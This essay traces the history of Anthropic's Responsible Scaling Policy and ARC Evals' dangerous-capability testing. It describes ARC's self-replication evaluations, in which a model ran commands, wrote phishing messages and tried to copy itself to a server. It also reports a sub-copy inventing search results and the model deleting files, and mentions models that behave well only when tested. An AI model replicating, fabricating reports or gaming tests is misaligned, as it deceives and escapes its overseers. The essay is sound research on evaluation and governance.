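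A developer can also miss an ability because nobody has asked about it. Amodei said on the podcast that hundreds of people might use a model for days before one of them found out whether it knew anything about cricket. Ganguli and colleagues gave models of different sizes short descriptions of real defendants in Florida and had them predict who would reoffend. The models weren't built for this, and the researchers thought nobody should use them for it. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent for COMPAS, a commercial risk-scoring program. When the descriptions mentioned race, the model wrongly predicted reoffending 2.21 times as often for Black defendants as for white ones. The ratio for COMPAS was 1.92, although COMPAS made more such errors about both groups.

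If this is right, a developer can't rely on tests of its previous model, since anyone who tested GPT-3 at 13 billion parameters would have concluded that it could hardly add. The developer has to test each larger model, and test partway through any training run that covers a big increase in scale. Fixed tests aren't enough, because they only measure abilities that somebody has thought of. Ganguli and colleagues therefore wanted tools that search for new abilities, and asked whether any early indicators could predict a jump in ability.

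Anthropic linked to the 2022 paper in the part of the RSP on how it will test models. Both documents also compare the work to building an aeroplane in flight, but the image is too common to be strong evidence of a connection. Ganguli and colleagues suggested that companies try new kinds of oversight, such as directors who represent civil society, and Anthropic later gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to choose some of the company's directors.

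They measured harms such as bias and abusive language, and they expected companies to go on building and releasing larger models. They did not suggest that a developer should stop at any point. By February 2022 Anthropic had published its reason for testing, but it had not said what a developer should do if a test turned out badly.

### The decision to hold back Claude

In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), a long statement of its beliefs and strategy, Anthropic wrote that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. Perrigo writes that training ended in the summer, when Anthropic had about 50 staff, and that ChatGPT came out about three months after the decision. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the delay lasted "roughly six months", which fits a decision around the end of August and a release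 the following March.

He gave the Council two reasons. The technology was so new that Anthropic wasn't sure how safe it was, and the company wasn't sure it wanted to start a race. In the March 2023 statement, Anthropic presented the delay as part of a general practice. It said it generally didn't publish research on making models more capable, because it didn't want to speed up progress, and was careful about demonstrating what its best models could do. On an Indian podcast in 2026, Amodei again said that he had feared an arms race. He called the decision "very commercially expensive", according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026), and NDTV reported that it had lost Anthropic the lead in the market.

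These explanations all date from after ChatGPT's success, which made the decision look far more costly than it could have in the summer of 2022. Nobody at Anthropic could have known then that a free chatbot would become one of the most popular products in the world. Perrigo's estimate that the delay probably cost billions of dollars depends on that hindsight. In 2024, Amodei told Perrigo that the decision was probably right but "not totally clear-cut".

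Anthropic may also have had commercial reasons to delay releasing Claude. It had raised $580 million in April 2022 for large-scale experiments on the safety of AI models, so it could afford to wait for revenue. Perrigo reports that many people in AI safety took the delay as a sign that Anthropic put safety before money. Their trust helps a young company that hires from their community. Jack Clark told Perrigo that Anthropic's essential bet was that "a safer technology makes more money". None of this shows that Anthropic held Claude back for commercial reasons, and a company that cared only about money would more likely have released it. But Anthropic had less to lose commercially when it chose the delay than it later appeared.

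Like the staged release of GPT-2, this limited release but not training, and Anthropic announced no test that Claude had to pass. It also failed to prevent a race, because OpenAI released ChatGPT anyway. Amodei compared his position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people who each follow their own interest end up worse off than if they had cooperated. He told Perrigo that the market rewards companies for taking risks, and that he wanted to change the incentives for all of them. He was speaking after the RSP came out, so he may have drawn this lesson later. But it matches the founders' recollection that, in late 2022, he and Paul Christiano were looking for a limit on scaling that other companies would accept.

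### Did Anthropic promise to stay behind the frontier?

In the March 2022 interview, Amodei said that Anthropic shouldn't race ahead of other developers. Some people who spoke to him privately came away thinking that the company had promised not to.

Moskovitz, the early investor, is one of them. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports his impression that Anthropic had committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, has described a similar conversation with Amodei in late October 2022. Gwern understood that Anthropic would build frontier models for research but release only second-best ones, and would wait for others to move first. People began to argue about this in public in March 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3, by some measures the most capable model then available to the public.

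Critics think that Anthropic gained support from people who worried about a race, then joined the race without admitting that its policy had changed. Defenders reply that Anthropic never promised to stay back. According to the forum post itself, staying back was Anthropic's general attitude around 2022 but "not a hard public commitment". Others who knew the staff remember only talk of thinking carefully about releases. Some also argue that Claude 3 was so little better than the year-old GPT-4 that it hardly advanced the state of the art.

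The evidence is thin. A commenter under *Anthropic AI made the right call*, another post in this debate, summed up the claim as an impression, given privately by senior staff, that Anthropic would stay behind the frontier or at it, and added that nobody has quotes. Staying behind the frontier is a much stronger promise than staying at it. Amodei's public statements in 2022 fit the weaker promise, since he wanted models "reasonably close to state of the art" and talked about what Anthropic should do, not what it would do. Two people who don't seem to have discussed it with each other at the time remember something stronger, so he probably did encourage the belief. It is impossible to establish from public evidence whether he meant it as a commitment.

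Under the RSP, Anthropic could take the lead as long as it had the required safeguards, and would have to stop without them even if it was far behind. The policy contains no promise to stay behind other developers. A developer that made such a promise would be limited by its rivals' progress, so it might build something very dangerous once the leader had.

Anthropic's reasoning about releases changed during 2023. In March, it said it had begun releasing Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. In September, it ruled out that kind of argument for dangerous models. It would measure added risk against what people could already do with search engines and textbooks, not with other companies' language models. Otherwise each company could use the others' dangerous models to excuse its own.

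### "Core Views on AI Safety"

*Core views*, published on 8 March 2023, is the fullest account of what Anthropic believed before it had a policy. It begins with the pace of AI progress. The founders' work at OpenAI had shown that developers were using much more computation each year and that this made models better. In 2019 several obstacles had seemed likely to stop this progress, but developers had since overcome two of them, logical reasoning and the ability to handle images as well as text. Training a top model still cost far less than the Hubble Space Telescope or the Large Hadron Collider, so spending could still grow a lot.

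According to a footnote, GPT-3 had used about 250 times as much computation as GPT-2, and Anthropic guessed that the best models of 2023 had used about 50 times as much as GPT-3. It expected another thousandfold increase over the next five years. Many of its staff felt that a jump of that size could produce human-level performance on most tasks, though Anthropic admitted that this was intuition. It thought that the public facts alone supported a more than 10 per cent chance of broadly human-level AI within ten years. Its own staff tended to think rapid progress more likely than not, but Anthropic conceded that working on AI might have biased them.

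Anthropic saw two kinds of danger in this. The first is that people may fail to control a system more capable than they are. People who supervise a very capable AI would be like a chess novice trying to spot a grandmaster's bad moves. The second is that rapid progress would disrupt jobs and the balance of power between countries, and could push companies or governments to deploy systems they had no good reason to trust.

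How hard it would be to make AI safe was an open question, so Anthropic described three possibilities:

- In the optimistic scenario, existing methods such as training on human feedback are already largely sufficient. The main problems are misuse and social disruption, and Anthropic would put more of its effort into those.
- In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is a real possibility, but researchers can prevent it with a great deal of work. Anthropic expected to be most useful here, by finding safer ways to train powerful systems and spreading them.
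- In the pessimistic scenario, nobody can control a system much more capable than people, and so nobody should build one. Anthropic would gather evidence of this and "sound the alarm" so that the world's institutions could prevent dangerous AI. If the problem was nearly but not quite hopeless, it might call for a halt to AI progress while researchers worked on safety.

The scenarios are hard to tell apart because a pessimistic one might look like an optimistic one until somebody built a very powerful system. A model that behaves perfectly in every test may be safe, or it may have learned to behave well when people test it. Anthropic hoped that interpretability research would eventually distinguish these two cases by examining the model's internal workings. Until then, it said, developers should assume they might be in the pessimistic scenario unless they had sufficient evidence they were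 not.

That puts the burden of proof on the developer, much as the RSP's early sketch of ASL-4 does, where Anthropic expected to need an "affirmative case" that a model would not try to undermine its safety measures. But the pessimistic plan in *Core views* is mostly to persuade other people. It doesn't specify what evidence would be enough, who at Anthropic would judge it, or when the company would halt its own training. Amodei repeated the three scenarios to Perrigo in 2024 and said that he couldn't yet go to a government and declare a clear and present danger, because "I don't think it would be credible". The RSP's promise to pause is narrower and more practical, since only Anthropic would have to stop, at a defined point, and it wouldn't first have to prove to the world that safety was impossible.

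Anthropic justified building such models by arguing that the most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human ability, and that some safety methods work only on large models. One of these is Constitutional AI, Anthropic's technique of training a model to criticise and correct its own answers according to written principles, which requires a model capable of criticism. Researchers also need to see how safety methods change with scale, and if large models are very dangerous, only people who work with them can show it. Buying access to another company's model wouldn't be enough, because researchers need full control of a model to retrain it or study its internals.

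Anthropic acknowledged that this reasoning could lead it to speed up the technology it feared, and called this "a balancing act". Matuschak found the statement unpersuasive in *Anthropic*, his notes on it. He objected that it did not discuss incentives, although the founders, investors and employees would all have strong reasons to accelerate. He also objected that it did not explain how Anthropic's actions would affect other laboratories, or why they would pay attention to its safety research. The first objection is a good one. Anthropic's answer in *Core views* amounts to saying that it worries about the trade-off when it makes decisions, which outsiders cannot check.

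### A plan for public commitments

In one sentence at the end of its statement's argument for frontier research, Anthropic said it planned to make "externally legible commitments". It would develop models past "a certain capability threshold" only if it could meet safety standards, and it would let an independent outside organisation evaluate its model.

Most of this plan reappears in the policy that Anthropic published that September.

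| Plan of March 2023 | Policy of September 2023 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic will make commitments "in the near future". | The policy took effect 195 days later. |
| Outsiders will be able to read and understand them. | Anthropic published the policy and promised to record every change in it before acting on the change. |
| The limit applies to developing models. | The limit applies to training, and a further set of conditions applies to release. |
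| There is "a certain capability threshold". | There is a series of levels. Anthropic defined ASL-3 and promised to define ASL-4 before it first trained an ASL-3 model. |
| Anthropic must be able to meet safety standards. | Anthropic listed the measures for ASL-3 and promised to pause if they weren't ready. |
| An independent organisation will evaluate the model's capabilities and its safety. | ARC Evals advised on the tests, and outside experts helped to develop those for biological weapons. No outside body had to evaluate each model. |

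The RSP weakened the part of the plan about outside evaluation. ARC Evals' parent organisation had helped to test an earlier model for the ability to act on its own, and Anthropic planned to keep consulting it. But under the RSP, Anthropic runs the tests and decides whether a model has passed. External audits of its safety measures appear only in its guesses about ASL-4. Few organisations in 2023 could have evaluated a frontier model, which may explain the change, but it removed the part of the plan that would have done most to answer a critic like Matuschak.

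The other parts became more demanding or more exact. In March, Anthropic had outlined a policy but hadn't named any dangerous ability that would count towards the threshold or any safeguard that it would require.

This sentence is the strongest dated evidence for the prior-planning explanation. It combines a capability threshold, required safeguards and a limit on training, which no earlier public document from the founders had done. It supports their recollection that they were already discussing such a scheme in late 2022. Anthropic published it two weeks before the open letter that called for a pause and more than four months before the White House commitments, so the company cannot have taken the idea from either.

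Anthropic announced the plan after the surge of attention had begun. ChatGPT had been out for 98 days, and by its own account Anthropic was explaining its views then because more people had become aware of AI progress. Someone who favours the political-response explanation can also point out that a plan is easy to announce. Anthropic could have let the sentence lapse, as companies often do, and the political events of the following months may have led it to turn that sentence into a detailed policy.

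### The money for the next model

Anthropic also faced commercial pressure in those weeks. On the day it published *Core views*, The Information reported that it was raising money at a valuation of $4.1 billion. A month later, TechCrunch obtained a presentation that Anthropic had prepared for investors. AIwire's *AI Startup Anthropic Pursues $5B Investment for OpenAI Showdown* (2023) summarised TechCrunch's report that Anthropic wanted $5 billion over two years to compete with OpenAI and enter a dozen major industries.

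The money would pay for a model provisionally named "Claude-Next". Anthropic intended it to be ten times as capable as the most powerful AI of the day and expected to spend a billion dollars on it over 18 months, according to the extract in Slashdot's *Inside Google-Backed Anthropic's $5 Billion, 4-Year Plan To Take on OpenAI*. The presentation also predicted that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up.

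This is hard to reconcile with what Amodei had said a year earlier about not building models "way bigger" than everyone else's. The two positions don't flatly contradict each other, because rivals would also improve during those 18 months, and a company that needs billions of dollars has to make its plans sound ambitious. *Core views* had also openly argued for working at the frontier. But Anthropic told investors in the presentation that it could win a competitive race, though *Core views* had described such races as a danger. When it closed the funding round in May, Anthropic emphasised its work on making AI easier to control and more honest about its limits. A partner at Spark Capital, one of the investors, joined the board, which would later have to approve any change to the RSP.

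The fundraising also suggests a reason for the policy that had little to do with politicians. Anthropic was planning a much larger model, for which it later raised billions from investors including Amazon and Google, and some of its staff and early backers feared that kind of model. It therefore had a more urgent need to decide when to stop scaling than a company that intended to stay small and do research. When the policy came out, Anthropic wrote that there was a real risk that the next generation of models would reach ASL-3, and that the constraints might begin to matter within "the next year or two". The 18 months it had allowed for Claude-Next would end in the autumn of 2024.

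## How the idea passed between Anthropic and ARC Evals

When Anthropic said in March 2023 that it planned to make public commitments about scaling, a team in Berkeley had already spent months working out what such commitments might contain. The team, which became known as ARC Evals, was part of Paul Christiano's nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center (ARC). Beth Barnes, who had left OpenAI in summer 2022, ran the team.

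### A rule in a job advertisement

Some OpenAI staff were discussing tests for dangerous abilities by the spring of 2022. Two people described the idea's origins online more than two years later. One, a member of the team involved, remembered talks between Barnes and a colleague, Jade Leung, and thought the idea was mostly theirs. The other recalled first hearing the proposal in April 2022. Neither ruled out that Anthropic, which was also trying to make its models misbehave, had thought of it first.

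Barnes continued the work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which soon needed staff. *Who's hiring?* (Buonanno and Lizka, 2022) was a thread for job advertisements on the Effective Altruism Forum, open from 27 May to the end of September. ARC staff wrote there that they wanted to create measurements that AI companies could build commitments around. For example, a company that reached "capability threshold X" would not train a larger model until it had reached "alignment threshold Y".

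That is the central rule of a responsible scaling policy, and ARC almost certainly published it at least two months before ChatGPT came out. Neither the excitement over chatbots nor any government's reaction to them can have prompted it. This is better evidence for an early origin than anything Anthropic's founders had published by then, although it comes from a different organisation.

In a longer version of the advertisement, also from before December 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) team said companies should commit not to scale up or deploy models beyond a certain level of ability until those models were sufficiently aligned, meaning that they reliably tried to do what people intended. The new researcher would help design "protocols that labs could follow" when deciding whether to scale or release models. In the meantime, ARC would test companies' models before release "as a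 warm-up to stronger commitments in the future". Barnes reported to Christiano, and Holden Karnofsky advised her.

### The conversation of late 2022

In the founders' conversation that Anthropic released in December 2024, Amodei also explained why he and Christiano had moved from a single cap on scaling to a series of thresholds. They thought it strange for a company to stop at one point and later lift the limit. Christiano designed the scheme as a third party, while people at Anthropic worked on how it should operate within the company.

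Amodei dated their first discussion to "late 2022", which could be before or after ChatGPT's release. In AXRP's *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024), a podcast episode released five months before the founders' conversation, Barnes said that she, Christiano and their colleague Hjalmar Wijk had been thinking since late 2022 about what companies should commit to. But she wasn't sure exactly when Christiano had been talking to Anthropic. Her account supports Amodei's date but doesn't confirm that the discussion took place.

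The exact week matters less because ARC had already written down the basic rule in its advertisement by the autumn. The rule looks much like the single cap that Amodei says the discussion began with, since it has one level of ability and one condition for going further. Christiano may well have brought the cap to the discussion, and he and Amodei may then have divided it into steps. Amodei's account is consistent with this, because he said only that they first talked about the idea then. Alternatively, ARC may have had several thresholds in mind all along and used X and Y as shorthand. No public document from 2022 shows Amodei arriving at either version by himself.

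### Testing whether a model could survive on its own

A commitment to stop at a given threshold has no force until somebody can measure whether a model has reached it. In a talk early in 2023, Barnes described how ARC was trying to develop such measurements. Barnes (2023) argued in *Safety evaluations and standards for AI* that people who build a catastrophically dangerous system will probably have made one of two mistakes: they wrongly think it is safe, or they know it is risky but expect somebody else to build something dangerous anyway. A good test would correct the first mistake. If companies also agreed in advance what they would do when a model failed the test, each would feel less pressure from the others.

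ARC chose to test for self-replication because many of the disasters the team could imagine involved a model spreading across the internet, and a model would probably manage that before it could do anything worse. ARC connected a language model to a small program that let it run commands on a server, reason in writing and hand subtasks to new copies of itself. Staff then gave it tasks it would need to do to survive, such as improving its own code, writing a convincing phishing message, or paying for a server and installing a copy of itself there. When a task involved a crime, a person made up the victim's replies.

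OpenAI's text-davinci-003, one of the best public models of the time, failed badly. When ARC asked it to improve the program it was running on, it sensibly delegated part of the job to a second copy. That copy searched a file and found nothing, but reported that it had found matches and sent back an invented summary of them. The model also tended to delete all the files on its server. Barnes thought it had too many problems for further training to fix, but she could now imagine a model that succeeded.

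In these experiments, the model did not refuse to try to take over the world. Barnes said ARC felt safe only because the model wasn't able to do it. This helps explain why the "alignment threshold" of the 2022 advertisement is much less prominent in Anthropic's policy. Nobody could yet show that a model was aligned, but a company could test its capabilities, protect its weights and try to block misuse.

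OpenAI and Anthropic both gave ARC early access to their models. Barnes summarised the results on 17 March, according to METR's *Update on ARC's recent eval efforts* (2023). Neither GPT-4 nor Claude could plan and carry out the dangerous activities unaided, but they had some success at browsing the internet, getting people to do things for them and making long-term plans. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 was "probably not yet capable" of replicating and gathering resources by itself. Barnes called the testing "insufficient for many reasons", and has since described such work as research collaborations, not audits. The testing was much closer to the warm-up that ARC had advertised the year before than to an audit.

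ARC's tests are the part of its work most directly visible in the policy. Anthropic decided that a model would count as ASL-3 if it succeeded at half of a list of self-replication tasks, which it developed in consultation with Christiano and ARC Evals. By then, Anthropic and six other companies had also told the White House that they would test for self-replication. In another job advertisement, *Generalist Software Engineer, Web Dev and ML focus*, ARC Evals took credit for making such tests standard and gave the companies' pledge as an example. Recruiters have a reason to boast, but ARC had been running these tests for months before the pledge, which supports the team's claim and suggests that the idea did not come from politicians.

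### Karnofsky's leave of absence

Holden Karnofsky was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, and the husband of Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. On 23 February 2023, he announced in *Taking a leave of absence from Open Philanthropy* (Karnofsky, 2023) that he would take about three months off to explore working directly on AI safety. He would begin with safety standards, by which he meant written expectations that companies would not build or deploy systems that tests showed to be too dangerous. Companies would enforce the standards themselves at first, and governments might do so later.

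He wanted to help ARC and others "hammer out standards" that were strict enough to protect people and practical enough for major companies to sign. He added that some companies had shown "significant interest". His leave began on 8 March, the day Anthropic published its plan for commitments in *Core views*. The shared date may be a coincidence, but the two announcements show that, two weeks before the open letter calling for a pause, ARC was designing standards and at least one company was preparing to adopt something like them.

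This fits poorly with the political-response explanation, which implies that the concrete work began only once officials started to call. But Barnes and Karnofsky were already thinking about governments. Barnes said in her talk that she hoped to write a very good set of standards and "have some friendly labs sign up to them" before policymakers were much involved. Governments could then make the standards mandatory. This suggests that ARC expected politicians to take up the subject and wanted to have standards ready when they did.

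### From one standard to a policy for each company

ARC's design changed considerably before publication. Barnes told AXRP that the team first considered a fairly open-ended process in which a company would argue that its model was safe and somebody would review the argument. They then moved towards a common standard that would list the steps every company had to take after each test, and when to take them.

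The common standard ran into trouble because the companies differed too much. Google already had teams and isolated machines to protect people's Gmail data, so it could meet some security requirements fairly easily. OpenAI had no such team. But a smaller company might find it easier to do long scientific studies of what its model could do. A standard that was fair to all of them would have needed complicated conditions and exceptions, and anything simpler would have been far stricter than necessary. ARC therefore decided to let each company name its own red lines, and hoped that outside pressure would improve them over time.

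This is why Anthropic wrote its own policy instead of signing ARC's. Amodei told the British summit that he had spent 10 to 20 per cent of his time on the policy over three months. That comes to between 6 and 13 working days, which is a lot of a chief executive's time for a document about models that did not yet exist. His co-founder's half-time work over the same period comes to about 32 days.

The three months may have begun before mid-June 2023, at any time after Anthropic announced its plan in March, because the board would have had to approve a finished draft. Amodei said at the summit that he had written several drafts himself, but a year later he remembered writing "at least one", among many by other people. His first account is probably more accurate because he gave it within weeks of finishing, although he was also urging other executives to get personally involved.

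He had help with the ideas as well as the writing. In the 2024 conversation, another founder, evidently Daniela Amodei, said that Dario, Christiano, Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan, among many others, had worked on the policy's big ideas. Of those four, only Christiano didn't work at Anthropic.

The drafting therefore took place mostly or entirely after AI had become a political issue, but ARC had begun designing the underlying scheme before then. Even if the idea did not come from the politics of 2023, those politics may have given Amodei a reason to spend that summer writing it up.

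### Anthropic publishes first

Amodei said in 2024 that Christiano announced the concept and that Anthropic followed "within a month or two". Taken literally, the order is wrong. Anthropic published its policy on 19 September 2023, a week before ARC Evals published its proposal on 26 September. In a footnote to the proposal, now called METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, ARC Evals directed readers to Anthropic's post.

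Amodei may simply have reversed the order. He may also have been thinking of a private announcement, and there are several signs that ARC's framework had been circulating before September:

- On 19 September, Anthropic thanked ARC Evals for originating and leading the development of the "ARC Responsible Scaling Policy framework". Nobody outside ARC's circle could yet have read a published version.
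- ARC Evals began its own post a week later by saying that it had been consulting several parties. It cited a speech by Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, and a press release from a Californian state senator, both of whom had discussed "responsible scaling".
- Barnes says that ARC had been talking to other companies too, encouraging them to write policies and helping them to manage the work.
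- The author of *Safety standards*, an online post about rules that a model's abilities trigger, could not tell which of its ideas were new, because the discussion had been "largely non-public".

*Safety standards* uses the older name for the idea, which Barnes and Karnofsky were both using early in 2023. By September the newer name had spread to politicians in two countries, who used it before ARC had published a definition. The framework, or at least a description of it, must therefore have been circulating over the summer.

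If Christiano presented the idea privately a month or two before Anthropic published its policy, he did so between mid-July and mid-August. Anthropic had been drafting since June at the latest. This timing fits Amodei's statement that the company was working on its own side of the problem while Christiano designed the general scheme. It doesn't fit ARC finishing its framework and then handing it over, and the policy described that framework as still "being developed".

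The order of publication also fits poorly with Amodei's reason for involving Christiano. If other companies were more likely to accept a proposal from a third party, the third party should have published first, but the first public responsible scaling policy was Anthropic's. Anthropic partly offset this by crediting ARC prominently. Nobody has explained publicly why Anthropic didn't wait another week.

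Amodei's mistake gives Christiano more credit than is consistent with the dates, so Amodei wasn't exaggerating Anthropic's lead. He had said at the summit that Anthropic was the first major company to publish such a policy. But reversing the order does make the plan sound tidier, as if a neutral designer had announced the idea and a company had then adopted it.

### What ARC Evals proposed

ARC Evals argued that people with very different opinions about AI could support a responsible scaling policy. Someone who thinks AI is extremely dangerous should want companies to stop when tests find dangerous abilities, while someone who thinks it is too early to worry should expect the tests to find nothing and companies to carry on. Both positions depend on accurate tests, and ARC Evals admitted that the science of testing was very new and might not be able to catch real warning signs without constant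 false alarms.

A good policy, in its view, has five components:

- **Limits:** the specific observations about a model's abilities that would make it unsafe to go on scaling.
- **Protections:** the safeguards that the developer needs in order to contain catastrophic risks.
- **Evaluation:** the procedures for catching early warning signs promptly.
- **Response:** whether the developer is prepared to pause if a model passes the limits and it can't improve its protections quickly, and how carefully it will handle a model that is already dangerous.
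- **Accountability:** how the developer makes sure that it keeps its promises, lets outsiders check and criticise them, and avoids changing them hastily or in secret.

ARC Evals showed how the parts fit together with an example about biological weapons, in which a model could guide a would-be terrorist through laboratory work that now takes an expert. The developer would need to stop users, including its own staff, from getting that help, and it would need computer security good enough to keep thieves from taking the model and removing the restrictions. If it lacked only the restrictions on use, it could keep the model but not deploy it, even internally. If it lacked the security, it would have to protect the model as well as it could and build no more models like it until its security improved. A developer that had both could keep offering the model for medical research.

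ARC Evals thought that if a model could cause human extinction, or could automate AI research and so quickly lead to one that could, adequate protection might depend on scientific advances that nobody could schedule. A policy might then commit the developer to pause indefinitely.

ARC Evals also suggested an exception that would let a developer keep scaling without adequate protections if it believed that its competitors' scaling was unacceptably dangerous and had tried everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the government that its own scaling was no longer safe.

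Anthropic's policy, published the week before, addressed each of the five headings, from its definition of ASL-3 to its rule that the board must approve changes. But ARC Evals did not sort models into numbered levels or mention biosafety laboratories, and it let each developer decide how many thresholds to have.

The published text is an imperfect guide to what ARC Evals intended, because the team revised it on 26 October after readers worried that it was offering these policies as a substitute for regulation or an immediate pause. In the revised paragraph, ARC Evals described the policies as a first step for companies to take themselves, "rather than designed for policymakers". It was answering critics six days before the British summit opened, so the paragraph isn't a neutral description of how the idea began. Barnes's talk from early in the year is a better guide. In it, she said she hoped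 that companies would go first and governments would follow.

### Who credits whom

The people involved have described the origin of the idea several times. In an October 2023 podcast interview, *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, Christiano told Patel that he had "been pushing for labs to adopt" these policies. He named Anthropic as a company that had written one and declined to discuss his conversations with others. The main accounts divide the credit as follows.

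| Date | Account | The general idea | Anthropic's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic | ARC Evals originated it and led its development. | ARC Evals helped, especially with tests of autonomy. |
| 26 September 2023 | METR | Christiano supplied much of the content and design. Karnofsky and Chris Painter, who worked on policy at ARC Evals, helped with framing and language. | ARC Evals cites it without claiming credit. |
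| 1 November 2023 | Amodei | ARC first suggested it. | Amodei devised the safety levels. |
| July 2024 | Barnes, to AXRP | It came mostly from ARC Evals, with "some amount of independent development". | Anthropic was the first to publish. |
| December 2024 | Amodei, to his co-founders | He and Christiano discussed it first, and Christiano then designed it. | The founders and others wrote many drafts. |

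Everyone gives Christiano or his organisation a leading part, but they disagree over whether Amodei helped invent the general idea or only adopted it. In 2023, neither Anthropic nor Amodei claimed that he had helped invent it. In 2024, one of his co-founders asked whose idea the policy was and suggested that it was his and Christiano's ("Was you and Paul?").

Amodei could have been telling the truth both times. In 2023 he wanted other companies and governments to adopt the idea, so he had a reason to present it as ARC's. He had no such reason when talking with his co-founders, though Anthropic made the video of that conversation for the public. Barnes runs the organisation that benefits if people think the idea came from ARC, but she volunteered the remark about independent development, which helps Anthropic. ARC's 2022 advertisement makes Christiano and Barnes the more likely source of the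 basic rule. Amodei probably contributed to the move from one cap to several thresholds, but he is the only person who has said so.

His claim to the levels is easier to accept because they are not in ARC Evals' proposal, Barnes spoke of them as Anthropic's, and nobody at ARC has said otherwise. Barnes also thought Anthropic had made clearer promises to stop than other companies had, and said she was more involved with its policy than with theirs.

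### Friends, relatives and a trustee

Very few people were involved, and most of them had known one another for years. Christiano had written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with Amodei and Chris Olah in 2016, and later led the team at OpenAI that worked on aligning language models. On the day Anthropic published its responsible scaling policy, the first that any company had adopted, it also announced the first five members of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, the outside body that would choose some of its directors. Christiano, the main designer of responsible scaling policies, was one of the five, according to *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*.

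One commenter on that announcement was surprised that people connected to Open Philanthropy held so many of the powerful roles, and reminded others that Karnofsky was married to Anthropic's president.

Karnofsky had the closest ties. He advised Barnes's team in 2022, when he still ran Open Philanthropy, and worked on standards with ARC from March 2023. His leave led to a permanent change, and on 27 July Karnofsky (2023) confirmed in *Alexander Berger is Now Sole CEO of Open Philanthropy* that he had handed over to Berger. Berger (2024) reported in *Holden Karnofsky is Leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment* that Karnofsky moved to the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, on 29 April 2024. He joined Anthropic full time in January 2025. The Berkman Klein Center's short biography, *Holden Karnofsky*, describes designing the company's Responsible Scaling Policy as a focus of his job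 at Anthropic.

A reader called Ofer raised this problem at the start, in a February 2023 reply to Karnofsky's announcement. Ofer pointed out that Karnofsky's wife owned shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic, and that companies could easily end up with self-regulation "mostly optimized to appear helpful" in order to keep governments away. A conflict of interest could influence such work without anyone acting in bad faith, because people are good at deceiving themselves.

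Karnofsky answered a month later. He said his wife had pledged to donate 80 per cent of her Anthropic shares, though the pledge was not legally binding. She had not pledged any of her OpenAI shares. He often began meetings by disclosing his conflict of interest, and might limit himself to giving advice or leave the subject altogether. He also argued that much of the advice on standards would come from direct employees of AI companies, who had a worse conflict than he did and whom nobody could sensibly exclude.

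This answer is partly fair, since in 2023 hardly anyone outside the companies knew how to test a frontier model. But ARC Evals did not disclose the conflict in its proposal that September. It thanked Karnofsky for help with the framing and language but did not mention his marriage.

These relationships are evidence that the policy was planned beforehand. An idea could have passed between ARC and Anthropic in late 2022 without any minister or official, among people who had worried about AI together since well before ChatGPT. Karnofsky had also described a general strategy with a place for both organisations. In 80,000 Hours' *How AI could take over the world*, he listed four things humanity needed to handle very advanced AI, two of which were standards and monitoring, and a successful and careful AI company.

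The evidence is not enough to infer that the group carried out a single plan, since people who shared a set of beliefs and talked often could have done all of this without anyone directing them. ARC tried two other designs before it settled on separate policies, worked with OpenAI as well as Anthropic, and encouraged several companies at once. The third party that was supposed to announce the idea first announced it second.

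The same relationships cast doubt on ARC's independence as a third party. Amodei wanted Christiano to design the scheme because he was outside Anthropic, but Christiano had worked with the founders before and soon became a trustee. A rival company that knew this might have seen the proposal as effectively Anthropic's own.

However, ARC's people weren't simply Anthropic's allies. Barnes held shares in OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, until she sold them in 2023, and she had made a legally binding pledge to give 80 per cent of them away. She had also signed an agreement not to disparage OpenAI, which forbade her to reveal its existence. Christiano told Patel that he thought even an immediate pause in AI development would do more good than harm, an opinion that didn't serve Anthropic's commercial interests. He also said he would be unhappy if Anthropic alone decided when to hand the future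 over to AI systems.

Even evaluators with no connection to Anthropic would have struggled to be independent on ARC's terms. Barnes told AXRP that no company was obliged to give her team access to its models, and that when one did, a confidentiality agreement usually prevented the team from publishing its findings without permission. Her team also had no power to tell a company what to do, and she said nobody should think of it as providing that kind of oversight. ARC Evals therefore lacked the guaranteed access and the right to publish that it would have needed to provide the independent evaluation Anthropic had promised in March 2023.

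## The AI safety levels and what they took from biosafety

Amodei modelled Anthropic's AI safety levels on the precautions that American laboratories take with dangerous microbes.

### Biosafety levels

A biosafety level (BSL) is a set of precautions for a laboratory that works with bacteria, viruses or other biological agents. The United States has four:

- BSL-1 is for agents that don't normally make healthy adults ill, such as harmless laboratory strains of *E. coli*. Staff wash their hands, wear basic protective clothing and can work at an open bench.
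- BSL-2 is for agents that cause disease but seldom spread through the air in a laboratory, such as salmonella. The laboratory restricts access, and staff use a ventilated cabinet for work that might create splashes or a fine spray.
- BSL-3 is for agents that can cause serious or fatal disease when people breathe them in, such as the tuberculosis bacterium. Staff enter through two sets of doors, air flows inwards, and all open work with the agent takes place in cabinets.
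- BSL-4 is for deadly agents that usually have no vaccine or treatment, such as Marburg virus. Staff work in sealed cabinets or wear full-body suits with their own air supply, in an isolated part of the building.

UNC's *Biological Safety Manual* describes containment and risk assessment as the two principles of biosafety. To choose a level, specialists first sort agents into four risk groups by how serious a disease they cause, how they spread, and whether a vaccine or treatment exists. An agent in group 3 usually needs BSL-3, but the laboratory also has to consider what its staff will do with the agent. For example, they can test blood samples for HIV at BSL-2 but should grow the virus in very large volumes only at BSL-3.

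The four biosafety levels are older than the 1970s arguments over genetic engineering, to which people often trace them. An early edition of *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*, the manual that defines the levels, took the format from a booklet that classified infectious agents by hazard, which laboratories had used since 1969.

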